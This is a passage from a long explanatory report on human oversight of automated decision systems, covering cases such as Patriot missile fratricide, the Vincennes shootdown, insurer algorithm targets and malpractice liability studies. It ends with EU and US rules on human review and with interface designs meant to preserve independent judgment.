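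In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator who hesitates allows the launch.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were watching for Iraqi missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without the aircrew noticing. The Patriot crew had no particular reason to disagree with the computer, so they did not set aside a doubt for lack of time. More time might still have saved the aircraft, because the inquiry found that the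 system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry identified other causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, when narrower criteria based on the known Iraqi threat would have been safer. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had poor information about what else was in the air. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.

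Before the second accident, commanders had kept Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that someone could take another look before anything fired. When the system misidentified radar interference as a ballistic missile, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But a ready launcher in automatic mode fires by itself, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, and a missile hit an American F/A-18.

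An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. His earlier study of the accidents, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), traces the problem to years of decisions about design and staffing. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this. Crews practised routines by rote, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

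Operators who knew how busy the sky was would have had good reason to question an alarm. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of fighting, compared with nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. At that ratio, a system that mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile would raise as many false alarms as real ones. The Board thought Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks much better than these conditions, and recommended giving operators more control.

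The Army had faced a similar problem in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, stray signals confused Patriot's radar, and in the early stages soldiers had no part in the decision to fire. Units later switched to a manual mode. After the 2003 accidents the Army changed its training again, and Hawley reports that it now teaches operators how to query the system's classifications. But in trials of three successive software versions, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, found that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. Operators may therefore not know what to look for, even when they have permission to intervene and a minute to do it.

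### Why the USS Sides stayed silent

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Its crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away, and its captain, David Carlson, had access to much the same data. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short history by the director of the Navy's history office, Carlson judged that the aircraft was an airliner but did not report this because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its advanced Aegis radar system, had better information.

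Carlson's own account, in an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, differs slightly. He concluded that the aircraft was no threat because it was slow, climbing and giving off no radar signals, but he had not yet identified it as an airliner. His specialists recognised its civilian code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. When Carlson heard that the cruiser intended to shoot, he began to doubt himself and thought, "He must know something I don't know." Participants in a study described by Lack and colleagues said almost the same about a model that contradicted medical facts, but Carlson was thinking of another captain, who had an intelligence team as well as Aegis.

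The crew, not Aegis, identified the airliner as a fighter. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the system tracked aircraft but left people to identify their type. A crew member detected a military signal, possibly from a plane on the ground at the airport the airliner had left, and attributed it to the airliner. Carlson therefore deferred to a crew's mistaken judgment, which seemed better informed than it was because of the equipment on their ship.

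Rank may also have discouraged Carlson. The captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, outranked him and had taken tactical command of the Sides. A month earlier, Carlson's predecessor, Robert Hattan, had protested by radio when Rogers ordered the Sides to fall in behind an Iranian warship. Headquarters agreed with Hattan and removed the Sides from Rogers's control. But Hattan held the same rank as Rogers and was objecting to a manoeuvre, which he could judge as well as anyone. Carlson, by contrast, would have had to claim within a few minutes that his interpretation of the radar picture was better than that of the crew on the most advanced ship in the fleet.

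About three minutes before the Vincennes launched its missiles, a lieutenant standing behind Rogers warned him that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Nobody else in the ship's command centre questioned the identification.

Only about seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire, and one of the official reviewers estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to decide. But according to the Naval Institute's article, Rogers had created much of this pressure himself by heading at top speed towards Iranian gunboats. Earlier decisions can leave too little time to reconsider a later one, even if nobody thought of them as having that effect.

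Cummings blames the accident on a display that did not show how quickly an aircraft was climbing or descending. The official investigation partly supports her. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended finding a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But the information was available on smaller consoles. While the airliner climbed, a crew member repeatedly reported that it was descending, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on these reports without checking his own console, because he trusted the people making them.

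The reviewers suspected that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew member to misread his screen. Cox's explanation is that the computer had reassigned the airliner's original track number to an American jet that really was descending, so when Rogers asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet. A better display could have helped with either problem on the Vincennes. It would have made less difference on the Sides, where Carlson could already see that the aircraft was climbing.

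### When only refusals need a reason

Most civilian experts have more than a minute to decide, but disagreeing with a recommendation can still take more time than they have. Suppose that accepting a recommendation takes one click and overriding it requires a written explanation that takes four minutes. A nurse who disagrees with ten recommendations in a shift would need 40 minutes to override them all, but less than a minute to accept them. If nurses accept recommendations to save time, a manager looking at the figures would see few overrides even when nurses often disagree with the software.

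If staff must explain overrides in writing, the hospital has a signed explanation to criticise when a patient is harmed after an override, whereas accepting bad advice leaves only a click on record. An employee who fears being sued may therefore prefer to accept the recommendation, even though a written reason might turn out to be the better defence.

Monitoring can add to the pressure to follow a recommendation. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65 percent of hospital nursing professionals said that AI tracked their behaviour. That figure covers surveillance in general, but a nurse who thinks management is counting overrides has another reason to avoid them.

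Some people overrule recommendations even when they have to give a reason. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, and required judges to explain any departure from it. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed their practice at first and then drifted back towards their old habits. The same requirement might have more effect on someone whose manager reads the explanations, because judges have secure posts and no supervisor in the courtroom.

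### Insurers and targets for agreement

Employers can discourage overrides without forbidding them, by rewarding staff for agreeing with the software. The best-known allegation concerns the American health insurer UnitedHealth and nH Predict, an algorithm that projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*, the health news site STAT reported, citing internal documents, that clinical employees had a goal of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected.

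For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee who approved one extra day would miss it. If it applied to an average over many patients, the employee could approve the day but would have to shorten someone else's stay to make up for it. Either way, meeting the goal would not show that patients were well enough to go home. An employee could have full permission to override the projection and still be unable to do so regularly without missing the goal.

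Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes the case as a proposed class action alleging that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict to deny coverage in violation of patients' insurance agreements. The plaintiffs also allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth says the tool is only "a guide".

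The court has so far decided which claims may go forward and what evidence the company must produce. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the judge ruled that federal law displaced several state-law claims but let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced its physicians in the named patients' cases. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the judge refused. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, including some on whether it had designed the algorithm to replace physicians' judgement. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes that this order did not decide the merits. The U.S. District Court for the District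 of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) shows the two sides still amending their filings and preparing expert evidence in September.

| Claim | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| UnitedHealth uses nH Predict in managing patients' care | The company acknowledges this |
| Managers set a goal of staying within 1 percent of the projection | STAT reported it from internal documents |
| The algorithm took the place of physicians' judgement | The plaintiffs allege it, and the company calls the tool a guide |
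| The denials broke the insurance agreements | The plaintiffs allege it, and the court has let the claim proceed |

The documents may show whether employees tried to depart from the projections and what happened to those who did. The lawsuit can't show how common such targets are among insurers.

### How discretion moves to system designers

An insurer's employee with a strict target can still approve a longer stay and accept the consequences, but in some public agencies nobody who deals with the public can make such an exception. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis explained how this happens in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), partly by looking at how the Dutch government awarded student grants.

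In a street-level bureaucracy, an official meets the applicant and uses judgement to apply the law. Suppose a student's grant depends on the parents' income, but the parents have broken off contact and pay nothing. The official can listen to the student and decide whether the case deserves an exception. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official enters the facts into a computer that guides the decision. If the form has a box for the parents' income but none for a family breakdown, the official may believe the student but has nowhere to record the reason for an exception.

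In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles ordinary cases without an official. It takes the applicant's income from another database, calculates the grant and issues the decision. The remaining staff mostly build and manage the system or answer questions from the public. A help-desk employee may agree that a result is unfair, but can usually only explain how to appeal.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion has moved to the people who design the system. Front-line officials used to decide case by case what counts as income, which records to trust and which exceptions to allow, and they might have decided differently for two similar students. Now a designer decides once for everybody. This is fairer if the decision is a good one, but if the designer forgot about estranged parents, every student in that position gets the same wrong answer.

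The designer may also regard the choice as a technical matter, although it determines what the law means in practice. Similarly, if the software behind Susan's rota gives little weight to nurses' requests, the person to persuade may be whoever chose its settings, and a ward manager may not know who that was.

### Managers' reasons for limiting overrides

Managers can have good reasons for making overrides difficult, such as consistency. The blood-sugar protocols that Morris and colleagues described could hardly have given similar results in different hospitals if every doctor had adjusted the doses by instinct.

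Overrides can also bring back biases that a common rule was meant to limit. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied bail decisions under the Kentucky law. Judges were more likely to override a recommendation to release a defendant with a moderate risk score without money bail if the defendant was black. The score could have biases of its own, but the judges' discretion added a racial disparity among defendants with the same rating.

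Operators sometimes have too little time to review each decision. Hawley criticises how the Army used Patriot, but he accepts that people could not handle a large salvo of ballistic missiles one at a time. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. Requiring an officer's approval for each launch might have saved the Tornado, but it might also have let a missile through.

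Cost is a more ambiguous reason to limit overrides. Each override takes staff time, and often a supervisor has to check it. But an employer may also save money when staff agree with the software, as an insurer does when patients leave rehabilitation on the projected day. That saving is not evidence that the overrides would have been wrong. A hospital or insurer that limits overrides to control costs should be able to show what happened to the patients whose longer stays it refused.

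### Whether overrides improve decisions

All of these reasons are stronger if people usually override the system when it is right. This is hard to check, because a decision can make it impossible to observe what would have happened otherwise. If a judge jails a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that defendant would have committed another offence.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail cases that courts had assigned to judges more or less at random, so they could compare judges who faced similar defendants. When overriding the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10 percent outperformed the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of relevant information it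 lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

The result supports limiting most of these judges' discretion, but banning all overrides would also prevent the good decisions of the remaining 10 percent. A target for the total number of overrides would not distinguish between the two groups either, and it takes many cases to tell which group a judge belongs to.

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so a wrong score could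 look out of place.

This is a narrower test than the one the judges faced, because a miscalculated score may conflict with plain facts in the file, while a correctly calculated score can mislead without anyone noticing. Another study of the same agency, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, compared the workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between the shares of black and white children whose cases went to investigation was 20 percent under the algorithm and 9 percent under the workers. This is evidence against the assumption that human discretion always adds bias, though it does not prove that the workers chose the right families.

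Allegheny also required a supervisor's approval to override some of the highest scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were still less likely to follow wrong scores in these cases, so the requirement did not stop them from using what they knew. However, the data cannot show how many other workers disagreed with a score but decided that asking a supervisor was not worth the trouble.

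## Liability and the legal duty of human review

Staff who have the time and permission to overrule a system may still worry about being sued if they are wrong. An American patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused an injury. The patient does not have to prove separately that the doctor followed or rejected the software's recommendation, but that choice can influence whether a jury thinks the doctor fell short.

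### Advice followed or refused, right or wrong

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor refuses the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | The patient usually does well and has nothing to sue over | The patient may come to harm and argue that the doctor ignored a warning |
| The advice is wrong | The patient may come to harm and argue that the doctor should have noticed the mistake | The patient usually does well and has nothing to sue over |

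Lawsuits arise mostly when a doctor follows wrong advice or rejects correct advice. In either case, courts have traditionally asked whether the patient received the care that competent doctors normally give. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) presented mock jurors with a scenario in which the standard dose of a cancer drug is 900 mg every three weeks, and the software sometimes recommends 4,500 mg. Under the traditional rule, a doctor who harms the patient by giving the higher dose risks being held liable, and pointing to the software's recommendation is unlikely to help. A doctor who gives the standard dose is normally not liable, even if the higher dose would have worked better.

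If the software recommends the standard dose, doctors who follow it are normally safe from liability, even when the dose is wrong for that patient, but they risk liability if they overrule it. This encourages doctors to use software to confirm what they would have done anyway. That protects patients from eccentric recommendations, but they lose out whenever an unusual one is better.

Missed diagnoses are harder to judge because they have no equivalent of a standard dose. A court has to decide whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed on the scan. If the software marked it, the patient's lawyer will point that out.

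Courts have had few chances to settle these questions. Sánchez cites an opinion article from September 2026 reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The article advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a better reason than "the system recommended it".

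The hospital may be liable as well as the doctor. It is usually responsible for the negligence of its employees, who include most nurses, and a patient might also argue that it chose or supervised the software carelessly. According to Medical Economics (2025), contracts between hospitals and software companies can also shift liability long before a case reaches court. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* notes that in Europe, physicians are not automatically liable for technical faults in a device, but the profession has not yet developed a standard for judging how they use AI.

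### The reasonable physician

American courts have traditionally judged doctors by customary practice, which each side's expert witnesses describe to the jury. Some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, which allows a jury to find that a common practice was inadequate. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence judges, adopted a version of this standard in 2024. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) explains that, under this version, reasonable care means the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians would regard as competent in comparable circumstances. States may adopt or reject the new standard, and many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice.

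Under either standard, a doctor's legal position changes once most colleagues use the software. If few hospitals have a sepsis alert, a doctor who never looks at it but examines the patient properly is doing what competent doctors do. Once nearly all competent doctors check the alert, failing to check it may itself be negligent, though the doctor still wouldn't have to follow it. A court would have to decide what competent use involves, such as how much weight to give the alert and whether to ask how well it works for similar patients.

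Doctors will probably gain legal protection for following decision-support software's unusual recommendations before they face much legal risk for refusing them. Many American courts protect a doctor whose practice has the support of a respectable minority of the profession. Once such a minority routinely acts on the software's unusual recommendations, this rule would start to protect doctors who follow them, while still protecting those who keep to the older treatment. Medical Economics reports that 18 American and European surgeons in focus groups did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so.

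Friedman and Kahn predicted that a physician who challenged a trusted system would have to challenge all the colleagues who accepted it. A legal standard based on what colleagues do could add the threat of a lawsuit to that social pressure.

### Mock jurors and the cancer drug

Tobia and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge doctors as the traditional rule would. In March 2020 they showed each participant one version of the cancer story. The software recommended either the standard dose or the higher one, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and in every version the patient came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Of the 2,060 people who finished, 1,356 remained in the analysis. Most of the others had failed questions about the story, and including them did not change the pattern.

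Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with data from 2023 and 2024. They analysed answers from 1,202 Americans, 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors. German judges rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, so doctors' opinions count for more there than a layperson's. The table arranges the average ratings by what the patient received (the paper misprints the 6.07 as 60.07):

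| Dose given | Software's advice | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Higher dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Higher | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Higher | Standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In 2020, the software's support raised the rating of either dose by 1.22 points, while giving the standard dose rather than the higher one raised the rating by only 0.68. The Americans in this study evidently cared about standard practice, which also matters in law, but they cared more about whether the doctor had agreed with the software.

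By 2023, the software's support made a difference of 0.42 points and the standard dose a difference of 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the pattern was the same, but the effect of the software's support had shrunk to about a third of its earlier size. The later study worded its question differently and excluded almost half of its American participants, so the drop does not prove that Americans had become less impressed by AI.

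In every sample, people gave the lowest rating to the doctor who overruled a standard recommendation and gave a patient five times the usual dose. A low rating is expected for such a dose, so the doctor who refused the software's advice to give it is a better test of whether people punish independent judgement. In 2020 Americans rated this doctor lower than the one who followed the same advice. In all three later samples the two ratings were statistically equivalent, meaning that any difference was at most moderate. Although standard care traditionally protects doctors from liability, these results suggest it may give little protection to a doctor who refuses unusual advice.

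The scale measured reasonableness, and nearly all the averages were above its midpoint of 4. Participants did not vote on whether to award damages, so although the ratings show which decisions seemed less reasonable, they don't establish which would result in liability.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI flagged

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked for a verdict. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed a bleed in the brain or an abnormality in the chest and were being sued. In some versions the radiologist had worked alone, and in others an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too. The results for the brain bleed were:

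| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in all four versions. When the AI had found the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient was about 19 percentage points higher than when there was no AI. Some increase is reasonable, since the radiologist had an extra warning and should perhaps have looked again. But the value of the warning depends on how reliable the system is, and jurors may overestimate its reliability. Bernstein suggested to AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, that patients might have unrealistically high expectations of AI.

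Lawsuits also give a misleading impression of how good a doctor's overrides are. Suppose a radiologist rejects 100 of an AI's flags for bleeding and is right about 90 of them. Those 90 patients have no reason to sue, so a jury will only hear about one of the other ten. The radiologist looks careless if the jurors know only that the AI correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist rejected the flag, but the rejection looks more like ordinary judgement if they also know that 90 of the 100 rejected flags were false alarms.

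This is a good reason to tell jurors about error rates, and Bernstein thinks doing so makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict the AI. However, the one figure Brown University gives for the effect, the fall from 50 to 33 percent, comes from the version in which the radiologist and the AI agreed.

How a radiologist uses the AI can also affect whether jurors find them liable. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up, published in March 2026, in which 282 mock jurors read about the same missed bleed. The AI had flagged the scan in both versions of the case. Nearly 75 percent thought a radiologist who read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53 percent for one who read it both before and after.

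The second reading made the radiologist look more careful, but it did not help this patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. The legal benefit might encourage hospitals to adopt two readings, although the experiment did not test whether a second reading catches more bleeds.

A radiologist can avoid the risk of contradicting the AI by ordering further tests for every flag. For the 100 disputed flags above, this would find ten bleeds and put 90 people through unnecessary tests. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with the AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients then suffer anxiety and discomfort. Radiologists do not face the same risk when they see something the AI missed, because they are unlikely to be sued for reporting an extra finding.

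Mock jurors read a few paragraphs, without hearing witnesses or arguing with one another as real jurors do. Most American malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, but jurors' attitudes can still affect settlements because the lawyers negotiating them try to predict what a jury would have decided.

### Clinicians' fear of being blamed

Doctors seem aware that they could be blamed whether they follow the software or overrule it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, physicians worried about their legal position if their own assessment differed from the software's. One gave the example of a tool that flags a patient as a suicide risk when the doctor has a different impression from talking to the patient. Another thought that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died,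 the psychiatrist would still be at fault.

*The Clinician's Veto*, a June 2026 survey of 136 American prescribers by LaRocco and colleagues, found the same worry. Of the respondents, 75 percent were physicians, 22 percent were nurse practitioners and the rest were physician assistants. It asked about systems that issue prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one, which goes further than decision support. Utah is already testing such a system to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs.

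At the end of the survey, 67 respondents wrote down what they thought the AI community was neglecting. LaRocco and colleagues report that these respondents' overriding concern was that clinicians would unfairly be held liable for the AI's mistakes. One wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." The answers do not show that most prescribers consider liability the biggest problem, because about half of the sample wrote nothing and LaRocco and colleagues do not report how many raised the issue.

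At most 5 percent of respondents accepted the AI acting alone for new prescriptions or refills of high-risk drugs, and only 23.5 percent accepted it for refills of low-risk drugs in uncomplicated patients. About two-thirds would permit AI prescribing only if the system passed cases to a clinician when its confidence was low.

That safeguard would give clinicians more control, but also more of the responsibility they were worried about. When a clinician had reviewed and approved a harmful prescription, respondents held that clinician slightly less responsible if the AI had been highly confident, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Prescribers may see a confident wrong answer as a partial excuse for a colleague who accepted it, but the difference is too small to relieve that colleague of much responsibility.

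Some American rules can make a defendant pay more than their share of the fault. Suppose a jury awards a patient $100,000 and finds the doctor 10 percent at fault and the software company 90 percent. If each pays only its own share, the doctor owes $10,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from either, so the doctor could have to pay all $100,000 if the company is bankrupt.

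Nguyen and colleagues explained rules of this kind to some of their mock jurors, with a calculator showing how much each party would have to pay. The jurors rarely changed their division of fault enough to alter who owed the full amount. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims do not lose compensation when jurors partly blame the software. Because the proposal covers users as well as companies, it could also increase the risk for a slightly careless doctor.

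According to Nguyen and colleagues, the European Union will hold producers strictly liable for AI products released from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove negligence. No American state has an equivalent rule for AI.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Legislators have tried to ensure that people can overrule software by requiring human review. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*).

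The wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires that the people in charge be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions particularly for systems that give recommendations. They must be able to decide, in any situation, not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

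Article 14 lets people overrule the system but does not protect them from the consequences of doing so. Even if the override button works, a manager could count how often an employee presses it.

The requirement to keep users aware of automation bias is modest too. The physicians in Qazi's trial had learned that language models make mistakes, but they still did worse when the advice contained errors. A system could therefore meet the requirement while its users continued to accept its mistakes.

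None of these requirements applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment effective 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first. Those standards will matter for Article 14 because it does not specify how much time reviewers should have or how many errors they should catch.

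### American federal and state rules

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 14, but human review affects whether medical software needs approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians can fall outside the definition of a device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

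The APACHE II equation would do well on this condition, since a doctor can check every measurement and add up the points, but a program that returned only "high risk" would do badly. A language model is harder to judge, because the reasons it gives for a recommendation may not be what produced it.

In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on decision-support software. According to LaRocco and colleagues, it distinguishes more clearly between software that counts as a device and software that does not, and treats autonomous agents as regulated devices. The FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. The condition in the 2016 law concerns whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, but a clinician with two minutes per patient may never review it.

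Some states regulate particular decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Software may assist but may not replace that person. An insurer that let an algorithm issue such refusals alone would clearly violate the law. The law is harder to apply to an insurer whose doctors sign every refusal but have a target for how often they agree with the algorithm.

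Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law on discrimination cases in which automated systems materially influenced an important decision, such as whom to hire. Courts must divide the blame between the companies that developed the system and those that used it, according to each company's degree of fault.

The rules on review and the law of negligence may give an expert conflicting incentives. A radiologist can have an explicit right to disregard the AI, and even a duty to think independently, but most mock jurors sided against a radiologist who used that right and was wrong.

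### Green's objection to mandatory oversight

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies. They typically allow an agency to use a risky algorithm on the condition that a person oversees it or makes the final decision. Green objects that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect. They often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides can introduce new mistakes and biases.

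If so, the human reviewer provides little protection but makes the system look acceptable. An agency can answer critics of an unreliable algorithm by saying that an official always has the last word. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software's maker can blame that official, who becomes a moral crumple zone. Without the requirement for human review, the agency might have had to explain why it was using such an algorithm at all. A speaker in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that too many people regard human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is looking over the system.

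How well the evidence supports Green's claim about human ability depends on the task. The claim fits most of the American bail judges and the family doctors in Madrid. It fits the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County less well, since they were less likely to follow wrong scores, but not every reviewer has as much other information as they did.

Green argues that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both. This would shift the burden from the official who has to catch errors to the agency that wants to use the system, without letting algorithms decide alone. It would also delay useful systems, and an agency might struggle to produce evidence about how people oversee a system before anyone has used it.

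### Conditions for effective oversight

Sarah Sterz and colleagues think the law can ask for more than the presence of a human. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), they list four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

- enough causal power over the system and its effects
- suitable access to knowledge about the situation
- self-control, meaning that they can act on their own decisions
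- intentions that fit the role

Suppose an insurer's doctor has to approve or reject 60 proposed refusals an hour. The doctor has causal power if rejecting a refusal gets the patient the treatment, but not if a manager routinely reverses the decision. One minute is too short to read a long medical record, so the doctor lacks suitable access to knowledge. After several hours, tiredness may weaken their self-control. If their bonus depends on agreeing with the software, they may no longer intend to look for errors. The insurer could truthfully say that a doctor had reviewed every case, even if the doctor met none of the four conditions.

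The conditions also help identify choices that exist only for show. Faas and colleagues suggest that an interface that only lets people approve or ignore a recommendation might meet legal requirements for human involvement. But they cite Sterz and colleagues' view that oversight based on pseudo-choices is ineffective and should not satisfy the AI Act. The participants in the drone experiment who had only one available action faced a pseudo-choice. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human involvement when a system's design leaves a person nothing useful to contribute.

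Sterz and colleagues answer Green only in part. Their list shows that oversight is often useless because of how an organisation sets up the job, which the organisation could change by giving reviewers more time or dropping a target. But some of Green's evidence concerns people who had time and good intentions and still could not tell right advice from wrong. For them, effective oversight depends on the condition about knowledge, and a regulator can't verify that condition by checking that an explanation appears on the screen. The regulator would need to know how many of the system's errors the reviewers catch, which is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they adopt a system.

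## Interfaces and workflows that keep overruling possible

To overrule a system well, a doctor has to form a view of the case, notice that the recommendation may be wrong, and be able to act on that doubt. Designers have tried to help with each step by changing what appears on the screen, when it appears and what the user has to do next. Some of these changes take time, and others make doctors less likely to follow correct advice, so a fair test has to count how often doctors reject correct advice as well as how often they catch errors.

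### Judging before seeing the advice

A system can show the doctor the patient's data but hide its recommendation until the doctor has entered a diagnosis. The order matters because doctors who read the recommendation first can't find out what they would have thought without it.

This measure targets anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that professionals assessing pathology samples moved their judgements more than halfway towards the software's, and that time pressure strengthened the effect. For a pathologist who would estimate 20 percent cancerous cells but sees a software estimate of 60, that means an answer above 40. Moving that far is reasonable if the software is more accurate, and a rushed pathologist may have good reason to rely on it. But more of the software's errors will then get through during the busiest hours.

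In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave student teachers 12 classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group of 80 answered before reading the AI's advice and could then revise, while another group of 80 read the advice first. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice treated the silence as a lack of engagement and suggested calling on pupils at random. Half of the recommendations contained an error of this kind, and the other half matched the answers of an expert panel.

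When the advice was misleading, students who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a right final answer (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 2.6) and 60 percent lower odds of copying the bad advice in full. When the advice was right, their odds of a right answer were 18 percent lower, but this difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with effects from a 40 percent reduction to a 13 percent increase.

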